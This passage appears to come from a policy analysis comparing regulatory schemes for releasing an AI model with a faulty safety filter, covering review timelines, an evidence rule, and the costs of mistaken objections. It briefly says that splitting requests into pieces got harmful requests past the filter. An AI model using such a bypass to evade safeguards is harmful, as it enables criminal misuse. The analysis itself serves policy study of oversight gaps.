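| 90 days after release | The public reads the summary on 21 October | The public reads it on 21 September, with the evidence for management's decision |

### Where the combined design fails

Even when everyone does their job, the extension may be too short. The team asked for two months, until 15 August, but the regulator's power expires on 23 July. The company could then release the model with a half-rebuilt filter. The AI Office could use its existing powers to restrict the model after release, while California's officials would need a court order or a new power.

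The regulator may also miss the danger if it has nobody who understands the test. In that case, the ten days pass, the model goes on sale on 23 June, and the 40 victims have a harder case than they would under current law. The logs show that the filter let through 70 of 100 requests and that people at the company knew it. But the best evidence for punitive damages in California is the chief executive's reply, which rule 4 keeps out of court. Legislators could let the state seek those damages instead, since rule 4 doesn't bind officials, but the victims would depend on the same government that missed the warning.

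Rule 4 would achieve less in Europe, because strict liability already gives companies less reason to fear a candid memo. To create the bar, legislators would also have to amend the new rules on disclosing evidence.

A mistaken objection costs the company about $13 million if officials clear it within ten business days. At that rate, the four mistaken alarms in the earlier set of ten cost about $52 million instead of $400 million. If officials make the same mistake as the team and use the full extension, one harmless model is 38 days late, which costs about $62 million. Rule 4 helps the company when an objection is mistaken, because a plaintiff in an unrelated case can't show the memo to a jury.

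The safety team can also be wrong by missing a danger. Suppose its testers never think of splitting requests into pieces. The filter passes their tests, no result crosses the threshold, and nobody objects, so the regulator receives no dissent record and has no special reason to look at the filter. The model goes on sale on 15 June with the same weakness, and the criminal finds it in December. None of the three timelines would have produced a warning, because each depends on somebody inside the company noticing the danger. Only an outsider testing the model independently might have found it.
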